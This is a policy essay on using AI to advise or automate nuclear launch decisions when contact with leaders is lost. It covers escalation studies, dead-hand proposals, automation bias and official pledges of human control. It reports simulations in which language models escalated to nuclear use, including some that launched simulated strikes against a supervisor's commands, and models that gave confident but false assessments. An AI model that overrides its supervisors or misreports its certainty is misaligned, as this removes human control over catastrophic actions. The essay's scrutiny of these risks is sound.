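Congress seems to have had this danger in mind. A defence act for 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, states as policy that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities". AI might be useful where no code exists, for example to judge whether a voice giving news on an improvised radio channel is synthetic.

### Setting out options

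The fifth task is to tell the commander what he could do next. A program on board could hold the standing instructions, the state of the weapons and the last known situation. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could turn these into a list of choices. The most useful list might be mainly further checks and their risks, such as surfacing to listen, waiting for the next scheduled broadcast or trying another aircraft. Leaving out a safe option would push the commander towards a launch, while leaving out a lawful order to retaliate would weaken deterrence if an enemy learned of the omission.

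Real examples for training hardly exist, so developers would have to rely on history, fiction and wargames. However, researchers have tested how language models act in invented nuclear crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two of these studies. In an early one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models act for imaginary nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and nuclear attacks occurred in rare cases. Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested twelve newer models and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

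In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Deadlines appeared to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident built into the game replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out war, though it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

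These results suggest that a system told to advise "before the silo is hit" might give different advice from one told it had all day. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed the models' choices. The models also played leaders who were trying to win a contest and were in full contact with their forces.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied which country was deciding, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

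Most of those nuclear answers were threats, which an isolated commander has no link to send. Reassuringly, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. But adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one raising a strategic nuclear strike, increased the share of nuclear answers for some models, by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM. A crew that had lost contact during a war would probably describe its situation in similar terms. The models also chose nuclear options more often for North Korea (31% of answers) than for the United States (10%), although Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

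Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. The test had no right answers and no human players for comparison, so it can't show that officers would do better. It also offered no option to seek more information, which an isolated commander most needs. The models that Payne and Jensen and colleagues tested are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

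### Rare events and deliberate deception

The 99% and 1% in the worked example would be very hard to establish in practice. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to General Hyten's record, a developer would need about 300 harmless silences without a false alarm to show that false alarms occur in fewer than 1% of them. Hyten's record contains no harmless silences. Showing 99% detection would take about 300 attacks.

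Developers would therefore use simulated data, and DIU says it will favour bidders who can generate or use it. Simulation can test whether a program copes with a situation its designers have imagined. A simulation built before the solar storm of 1967 would have included Soviet jamming but almost certainly not a record solar burst, so a program trained on it would have learned to make the same mistake as the officers.

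An enemy can also study the program and choose what to show it. In Payne's games, one model misread an opponent in this way. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, sometimes threatening more than it did. On the next turn, Gemini cited this gap and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Human analysts have made the same mistake with patient enemies, but a program copied to every submarine would make it on all of them at once.

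*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in how models answer simple questions. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. An enemy who knew which faults a diagnostic program had learned could try to disguise an attack as one of them.

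### Consistency and confidence

Kelly and colleagues at Google measured how often strong AI models fail at things most people find easy. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of the sets.

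The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16), so its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. The other half came from questions where the answers varied, which asking again would reveal. But a commander who asked a question of the first kind five times would get five wrong answers and might take their agreement as confirmation.

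A second model would be a weaker check than it seems, because two AI systems that agree may both be wrong for the same reason. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychological experiments, likewise found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to fail the same experiments.

Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This would matter if a commander showed a model a radar display or a chart. The test is harsh, because its designers kept only questions that some model had already failed, and the models had no tools. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they were given, which is below the best models' single-try score,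 and nobody measured whether they would be right every time. A specialised fault-finding program might behave differently from a general model.

An adviser's mistakes are less dangerous if it expresses doubt when it makes them. *CogGym* reports that the models' judgements were systematically overconfident compared with people's, and varied too little. In Kelly and colleagues' test, an AI judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the wrong answers it examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody counted how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so their doubt may not be a useful sign of error.

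The test closest to the case of an adviser that has lost its data involved severe weather. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed real American cases to an assistant based on Claude. With access to official alerts, the assistant never told users that conditions were calm during an active warning. Without access, it did so in 26 of 69 cases (38%). Telling it to disclose that it could not see the alerts did not lower the rate, which was 45%, though the difference could be due to chance.

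Even with the alerts restored, the assistant raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases where no warning was in force when it had only a plain instruction. A more carefully written instruction reduced this to zero. This is one researcher's test of one system, and storms are much better documented than nuclear attacks. Still, it shows that an AI cut off from its main source may answer confidently anyway, and that a few lines of instruction, written long before by someone far away, can affect whether it misses a real danger or raises a false alarm.

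### Automation bias

The commander might correct such errors, but people often give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, a tendency called automation bias. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants given a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. An isolated commander would have fewer instruments for checking the machine's advice.

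On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as a recent example of what can follow when forces rely on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The case is less clear than the experiment because journalists have also blamed outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November, so outsiders cannot say how much the AI contributed.

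Officers sometimes overrule machines. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The alarm was false because the system had misidentified reflected sunlight as rocket engines. But Petrov had a telephone, and ground radars detected no missiles. An isolated commander would have to overrule the machine without a telephone or radar data.

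A government could limit the harm by restricting the local program to reporting faults and suggesting communication routes, which a crew can test by making a repair or a call. The program would not be allowed to give any probability of attack, so its errors would mostly cause delay. An enemy who knew of the rule might try to disguise an attack as a fault. Delay is more dangerous for a silo crew, which could lose its missiles while looking for a broken circuit card, than for a submarine crew, which could look for days and still have its missiles.

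## The argument for delegation and automation, premise by premise

The case for passing launch authority to an officer or a machine when contact is lost rests on five premises:

1. A state can deter a nuclear attack only if retaliation is nearly certain.
2. An attacker could kill or cut off the leaders before they ordered retaliation.
3. Better communications cannot remove this danger.
4. A delegate, meaning an officer or an automatic system, would retaliate after a real attack.
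5. The delegate would seldom launch without one.

The first three premises concern the enemy and the communications links, so they are equally strong whoever or whatever the delegate is. The strength of the last two depends on whether the delegate is a person, a person advised by AI, or a machine.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed that the United States consider an AI system for ordering retaliation. The two had designed Air Force courses on NC3, and their main worry was that a president might not have time to decide on a response. Russia and China were building hypersonic missiles and cruise missiles that are hard to detect, and a RAND engineer they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses beforehand, and the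 system would detect the attack, select a response and direct the forces.

They offered this as the last of four options, after a force that could absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and missiles placed near the enemy to put it under the same time pressure. They called AI "no panacea" and said their main concern was not which option the United States picked. The reaction focused on the AI option. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man.

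*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) restates the argument more specifically. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and pick a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the preselected response that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a preselected response and authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy it was on.

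Despite the name, this system would react to incoming weapons rather than wait for the president's death or a loss of contact, so it could fire on sensor readings alone while the president was alive and reachable. Perimeter, by contrast, needed both a detected nuclear explosion and a loss of communication with the General Staff. Even if all five premises are true, they support a much narrower system than the one Lowther and McGiffin describe. The case for their system also requires that retaliation be worth far less after the warheads land.

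### How certain retaliation has to be

Cortino and Murphy write that deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that American forces can strike "under any circumstances". That is a higher standard than deterrence seems to need. Suppose an attacker thinks a decapitating strike has a 20% chance of preventing retaliation. An attacker that weighs gains against losses will strike only if it values victory more than four times as highly as it fears being destroyed. A government that expects to survive by doing nothing is very unlikely to attack at those odds.

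But in a crisis, a government may believe that the enemy is about to strike. It then compares a 20% chance of escaping retaliation if it attacks first with the near certainty of being hit if it waits. The wargame run by Schneider and colleagues gives this reply some support, since the only teams that used nuclear weapons had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Retaliation doesn't have to be nearly certain to deter an attack in ordinary times, but making it more certain has some value when war already looks likely.

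### Whether an attacker could cut off the leaders in time

Weak command systems make a secure second strike, the ability to survive an attack and retaliate, harder to acquire. Arceneaux points out that much of the literature on nuclear strategy treats it as easy.

Lowther and McGiffin's evidence that new weapons have made this danger much worse is less convincing. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the main reply to their article, goes through the Russian weapons one by one. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary warhead, but it is slower on a long route, which gives a president more time. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska and would struggle to get close enough to Washington. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast threaten the capital, but O'Brien notes that dozens of Soviet submarines could have delivered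 them during the Cold War.

O'Brien shows that the danger is old, but not that it is small. Edelman recalls that Robert McNamara thought a small missile force might destroy the known American command sites. Edelman also fears that Russia and China will draw the wrong lesson from Israel's killing of Hezbollah and Iranian commanders. However, the Iranian forces kept firing after their leaders were killed.

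The premise is less plausible the longer the attacker has to keep the leaders silent. A surprise strike could well prevent any order for the first half-hour, but preventing one for several days would be much harder.

### Better links and more time

The claim that better communications cannot remove the danger is literally true, because no link is certain to survive a nuclear war. We also have good reason to doubt that improvements will arrive on time or work as planned. Edelman's history of the Cold War finds that each administration that studied NC3 judged the earlier improvements inadequate or unfinished. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* recounts a Pentagon finding that much of the hardware and software connecting the system's parts had become obsolete. CSIS's *Updating Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that the Sentinel missile, Minuteman's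 planned replacement, will cost at least 81% more than planned and arrive several years late, largely because its command centres also need replacing.

But for the argument to hold, the danger that remains after improvement must also be larger than the danger delegation would create. Edelman would spend the money on flying command posts, including a $13 billion programme to replace the present E-4B aircraft by 2036, and would have senior officials rehearse succession, as they did under Reagan. Rehearsed succession keeps the decision with one civilian leader, so no additional officer or machine gains the power to start a war by mistake.

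O'Brien suggests some cheaper measures. The next presidential aircraft could regain the ability to refuel in the air, which would give a president hours more in a fairly safe place. Submarines could carry letters of last resort, as British ones do, though an American captain would also need the unlocking code. Such a letter can leave the decision to the captain, so O'Brien objects to automation but not to delegation as such.

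The other alternative is to make speed unnecessary by riding out the attack. Lowther and McGiffin list this as one of four options and say it would require a radical change of plan, such as putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. They object that it means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the forces and their communications. The first objection is weak because launching early does not stop warheads already in flight, so it could save lives only by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. The other two are serious, and submarines at sea are the main answer to them.

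The longer a force can safely wait for orders, the less it needs to delegate launch authority. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after an attack a legitimate leader has a 50% chance of reaching the submarines within an hour and a 95% chance within three days. The captains would have to decide whether to launch in half of all such wars if authority passed to them after one hour, but in only one in twenty if it passed after three days.

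Riding out an attack still depends on communications, because someone must eventually get orders to the submarines. In the 1970s Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to hold some forces in reserve, and Edelman recounts that the target planners at Strategic Air Command resisted partly because they doubted that NC3 could manage it. The problem has grown with China's arsenal, since a president who retaliated against Russia or China would need a reserve to deter the other. But it is easier to build links that engineers can restore within days than links that never fail. This part of the argument is stronger for a country such as North Korea, which has much less time to wait because it has no submarine force like the American one.

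### Whether the delegate would retaliate

An officer with delegated authority may die in the attack, hesitate or refuse to launch. A government can't be sure its generals would be more willing to retaliate than Denis Healey was. By the time the officer has to choose, deterrence has failed, and retaliation won't save the people killed in the attack.

The main attraction of automation is that it removes the possibility of a person refusing to launch. Lowther and McGiffin cite an American precedent, a device on early B-52 bombers that would detonate the aircraft's nuclear bombs if the crew was incapacitated and the plane fell below a set altitude. But an altimeter reading is a far simpler trigger than a judgement that the country is under nuclear attack.

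That judgement requires sensors and data links, which an attacker would try to destroy, and O'Brien doubts that software would cope with losing them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that plays the board game Go better than any human. O'Brien answers that both players in Go can see where every piece is, while a wartime system might not have such a complete view. It could launch on poor evidence if its designers let it act on partial data, but it might fail to launch after a real attack if they required full data.

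An officer with an AI adviser might recognise a real attack sooner. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reviews experiments in which people who saw a mistake lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. An officer who had seen the AI raise several false alarms in exercises might therefore ignore a real one.

| Delegate | After a real attack | After a harmless loss of contact |
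|---|---|---|
| A person | May be dead, hesitate or refuse | May misread the silence, but can wait and look for other evidence |
| A person advised by AI | May recognise the attack sooner, or distrust a correct alarm | May catch the AI's mistakes, or accept them because of automation bias |
| A machine | Cannot refuse, but may have lost its sensors | Acts on any error that meets its trigger condition, with nobody to doubt it |

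### Whether automated threats are more believable

If enemies expect an officer to refuse to launch, a machine might deter them better. The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a version of this claim. Their theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared a nuclear crisis to two drivers racing towards each other. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up control in a similar way.

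*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports experiments in which participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version of this threat, Putin himself would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on.

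The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the British public, and the second, in February 2024, covered about 1,060. The first survey's wording stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second left this out to make the test harder. In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament took the harder version, each reading both kinds of threat in random order.

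| Effect of automating the explicit threat | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Up 12 points | Higher | Up 0.6 points, which could be chance |
| Willingness to cross the line | 20% strongly opposed, against 11% | Lower, but could be chance | Support down 9 points |
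| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Higher | Up 1.6 points, which could be chance |

The politicians were therefore more willing to back down from an automated threat but no more inclined to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two guesses, both made after seeing the results: the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would be an easier excuse to give voters for backing down.

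Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and say large shares of both groups did not change their views. They warn NATO countries against building such a system, citing the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. They argue that the surest protection against automated threats is a stronger second strike, which would also give states that fear decapitation less reason to automate.

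The experiments provide only indirect evidence about delegation after a loss of contact. They tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first in support of an invasion, which people have good reason to doubt. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already believable, so automation may add less to it. The participants were also deciding whether to help an ally, not whether to launch a decapitating strike. A nine-point fall in support for helping Estonia is therefore very weak evidence of how much a dead hand would reduce the chance of nuclear attack.

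### Mistaken launches and deliberate provocation

Lowther's best reply to worries about AI error is that people are also "deeply flawed", and that the United States has avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of safeguards rather than perfect individuals. This is a fair point, and adding a person to a machine does not always help. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that the operators had the final decision on firing but trusted the radar system's wrong signals.

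The 2024 proposal applies the idea of layers to software. Several differently designed algorithms would assess the same question, and the system would pass on a result only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would have to step in. Suppose there are three algorithms, and each detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cases. If their errors are independent, all three would give a false alarm together in only one in a million cases without an attack. But all three would detect a real attack only 86% of the time (0.95³), so a person would have to step in during about one real attack in seven. After a decapitating strike, that person would have to be a subordinate with launch authority, so the automatic system would need predelegation as a backup.

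The three algorithms' errors would also not be independent if one intruder or one broken sensor fed them all the same false data. People can also introduce a shared error. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and that the resulting bias contributed to the Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983.

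The false data might also come from a third country. During the Cold War, strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a small nuclear power deliberately provokes a war between the two superpowers. Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that digital technology makes this more plausible because the provoker no longer needs a nuclear weapon. The provoker could instead interfere with early-warning satellites and radars or spread false information during a crisis. Johnson thinks attacks on warning systems are probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but that AI will make them easier.

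His opening example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The case shows that a senior official can believe a crude fake, but the minister only tweeted and a correction reached him quickly, whereas an isolated commander would get no correction.

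How much a third party must fake depends on the trigger condition. A single computer intrusion would be enough under a condition as broad as the one a wargame team proposed. If the condition also requires a confirmed nuclear explosion, the third party has to fool several kinds of physical sensor or detonate a real weapon. It must also make the delegate blame the intended country. An officer might hesitate if the supposed attacker had no motive, but a machine would hold back a launch for that reason only if its designers had foreseen the problem.

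### A break-even calculation

"Seldom" is too vague to settle whether delegation is worth its risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis carries a 2% chance of nuclear attack and that delegation would halve it by persuading the enemy that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. The gain is one percentage point. Suppose also that contact fails without any nuclear attack in 5% of crises, and let m be the share of those failures that end in a mistaken launch. Delegation then adds a risk of 0.05 × m, and the gain and the added risk are equal when:

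0.05 × m = 0.02 − 0.01, so m = 0.20

If more than 20% of the harmless failures end in a mistaken launch, delegation makes nuclear war more likely overall. The result changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Fall in the chance of attack | Crises in which contact fails without a nuclear attack | Highest tolerable share of failures ending in a launch |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | 5% | 20% |
| From 2% to 1.8% | 5% | 4% |
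| From 2% to 1% | 20% | 5% |
| From 2% to 1.8% | 20% | 1% |

The 20% limit applies to the whole force, so the limit for each commander is much lower. If seven commanders lose contact at once and judge independently, each one's chance of launching by mistake must be no more than about 3%. With 31 commanders, as in Iran, it must be no more than about 0.7%.

A system that fired on silence alone would turn every harmless failure into a launch, raising the total risk from 2% to 6%. If the system also required a nuclear explosion, and its detectors gave a false alarm in 1% of harmless failures, those failures would contribute only 0.05 percentage points and the total would fall to 1.05%. On these numbers, the trigger condition matters more than whether a person or a machine applies it. But the 1.05% figure depends on the detectors and the links failing independently, and the story of the 1968 crash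 near Thule gives some reason to doubt that they would.

Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least confident in their second-strike capability to accept the riskiest automation. These states would gain the most if delegation deterred an attack. They are also likely to have poorer communication links and fewer sensors, so they would lose communications more often for reasons other than an attack, and more of those failures would end in a launch.

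### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts every nuclear war as equally bad. A mistaken launch of the whole arsenal could be much worse than the attack that delegation was meant to deter, which might have been aimed at a few command posts. If the mistaken launch were twice as bad, the limit would fall from 20% to 10%.

Perimeter's claimed benefit, however, is that a leader who trusts the delegate can wait out an uncertain warning. If this cut the chance of a launch on a false alarm from 0.5% to 0.1% per crisis, the total gain would be 1.4 points and the limit would rise to 28%. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would not provide this benefit, because it would respond before the warheads landed.

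Other people's reactions could change the numbers in either direction. An enemy that feared setting off a dead hand might avoid attacking satellites that carry nuclear orders, so contact would fail less often. A third party that wanted a war would have a new reason to disrupt contact. In the first British survey, compared with the vaguer warning, both kinds of explicit nuclear threat made people see Russia as more dangerous and increased their support for military spending. Over several years, such reactions might lead to more crises.

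Secrecy has the largest effect. An enemy that does not know about delegation cannot be deterred by it, so the chance of attack stays at 2% and delegation only adds the risk of a mistaken launch. The tolerable share of failures that end in a launch therefore falls to zero. Soviet planners may have guessed that Eisenhower's secret instructions existed, but a guess probably deters less than a public statement.

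Announcing the system may not be enough either. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders dislike giving up control, that no state is likely to show an enemy its source code, and that a state could falsely claim to have automated its launches. If the enemy believed this bluff, the chance of attack would fall to 1% with no added risk of a mistaken launch. The state could not do as well with a system it described truthfully, so enemies have good reason to doubt such announcements. A government that published its trigger conditions to overcome this doubt would also be telling third parties what to fake to cause a launch.

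## What human control means when the leader cannot be reached

A government that gives an officer advance launch authority can truthfully promise that a human being will decide. If contact fails, though, the officer may have nothing to go on except a machine's conclusion. Most official statements on AI and nuclear weapons promise "human control", a phrase that covers three different demands:

- A person, not a machine, decides whether to launch.
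- The state's rules authorise that person to decide.
- The person has independent grounds for the decision, meaning evidence that does not all come through the machine whose conclusion they are judging.

### Four cases

| Case | Does a person decide? | Is the person authorised? | Are there independent grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president advised by AI | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if advisers can still check the original data |
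| A predelegated commander with working sensors | Yes | Yes, if the stated conditions hold | Yes |
| An isolated commander whose only evidence is an AI assessment | Yes | Only if the assessment is right | No |
| A duty crew that relays an automatic order | No, the crew only carries the order out | The leader made the decision in advance | No, and the crew has nothing to judge |

A person takes the last physical step in every case, so a promise to keep "a human in the loop" could cover all four.

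The president's case looks safest, since a president can at least telephone someone to ask about the evidence, but that evidence may be less independent than it seems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) notes that nobody has settled what meaningful control is when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about AI that leaders don't know they are using. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he describes how a language model's output could enter an ordinary intelligence report and later shape a nuclear decision. He wants analysts to disclose any use of such models in work that supports nuclear options.

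A commander who has working sensors and was given launch authority in advance meets all three demands. American law probably lets a president delegate that authority, and a flash detector and a radiation meter give the commander evidence that an AI has not interpreted. Critics of this arrangement object to the delegation itself.

A delegated commander depends on good evidence to stay within his authority. Suppose an isolated commander has valid permission to retaliate, but only after a nuclear attack has occurred. He can see that his links are dead, but his only evidence of an attack is the AI assessment. If that assessment is wrong, the permission never took effect, and he would launch without authority while believing he had it.

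The commander could still refuse to launch, which offers some protection. But he would have only his instinct to weigh against the machine's answer, and automation bias would push him towards accepting it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes how such deference can turn a "human in the loop", who makes the final decision, into a "human on the loop", who only watches the machine decide.

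The duty crew fails even the weakest demand unless its members may refuse to send the order, as Perimeter's crew reportedly may.

### What governments have promised

The broadest and oldest promise of human control by nuclear-armed states is in a 2022 UN working paper. In it, the United States, Britain and France undertook to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. If an AI assessment is an isolated commander's only evidence, it is clearly critical to informing the decision. On a strict reading, people would have to control how the assessment is made, and the commander could not rely on it alone. A looser reading would count him as "involved" because he reads the result.

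Shanahan notes that the paper never mentions AI, so its drafters may not have considered the question. British practice also suggests that a "sovereign decision" can include a submarine captain's decision under a letter of last resort. In 2023 the State Department put almost the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not specify which human must decide, or on what evidence, so their statement would not forbid an isolated human commander's own decision to launch. It would probably rule out a launch order sent by a machine, although a leader who had switched on an automatic system could argue that he had already made the decision.

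Congress wrote a narrower policy into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the provision, under which no use of AI should weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Turning a key is a positive human action, so the isolated commander would satisfy this wording. A crew that relays an automatic order might also satisfy it if the president had chosen the response beforehand. The provision does not cover how people inform the president's decision.

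The Trump administration restored the word "informing" in May 2026. In its national report for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, it promised that a human would stay "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. It is again arguable whether an isolated commander would satisfy this promise, since he would be the only human between the sensors and the decision. A later president could also drop the policy.

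France and China have focused more on who decides to use nuclear weapons. The French strategic review of July 2025, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), makes nuclear use "the sole responsibility of the President of the Republic". China's white paper of November 2025 describes a highly centralised command whose units act in the "strictest and most accurate compliance" with orders from the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. Taken literally, both texts would forbid a commander to launch on his own judgement, with or without AI. Neither explains what happens if the president or the commission is gone.

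China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". Its officials don't spell this out, but a unit that retaliated for an attack that had not happened would break that promise. Keeping the promise therefore requires accurate evidence of an attack, though it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico sponsored. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for it and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee vote a few weeks earlier was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

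The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The second passage would not stop the isolated commander, because his AI gives an assessment and leaves the decision to him. The first comes closer than any other current text to forbidding his launch, because it calls for oversight of the system as well as the decision. A commander who can't check an AI's data or compare its assessment with another source is hardly overseeing it. The preamble supports this reading, because it lists misleading outputs and automation bias among the dangers. But the resolution doesn't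 define adequate oversight, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against. The United States, Britain and France therefore opposed a text whose preamble approvingly quotes their own commitments. They may have disliked being asked to tell other states how they put the principle into practice, though the request was voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". American diplomats did complain about "a global governance regime", but they were explaining their vote on a separate, broader resolution about military AI.

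States did little in 2026 to define the principle of human control more precisely. The NPT review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, at a conference all nine of those states boycotted, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* reports that the major nuclear powers have not agreed on how to apply or enforce the idea of a human in the loop.

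### Russia's position

By early 2025, four of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises had made political statements in favour of human control. Russia, the fifth, did so later, in its national report for the 2026 conference. The report restates that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons, and it promises "decisive human involvement and judgment", including "strict control at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership". Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, welcomes this passage as new.

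Russia's promise requires more than the American statute in one respect, because it calls for decisive human judgement as well as human action. A crew that merely relays an automatic order acts without exercising that judgement. If the Perimeter crew is free to refuse the order, Russia can describe the system as consistent with its promise.

The isolated commander's case depends on which phrase has priority. He supplies human judgement, but the leadership can't exercise strict control over an officer it can't reach. Russia also says in its report that control of its weapons is centralised at all times and "is not transferred to anyone". The passage concerns Russian weapons in Belarus and the treaty's ban on giving nuclear weapons to other states, so although it appears to rule out predelegation, it is poor evidence of what a Russian officer may do after Moscow has been destroyed.

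Russia voted against the UN resolution, and its report helps to explain why a government might support the principle but oppose outside scrutiny. In it, Russia denies that more transparency automatically lowers strategic risk and warns that an ill-considered policy could raise it. Russia says new risk-reduction measures depend on the general state of relations between the powers and sees little use in them at present, but it intends to keep existing arrangements, including launch notifications and communication lines.

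### Rules on the evidence a delegate needs

The most direct remedy would be a standing order saying that an AI assessment alone never satisfies a trigger condition. Eisenhower's instructions already required commanders to confirm a nuclear attack by approved procedures. A modern version could require reports that come from sensors working in physically different ways and that the commander can read without the AI.

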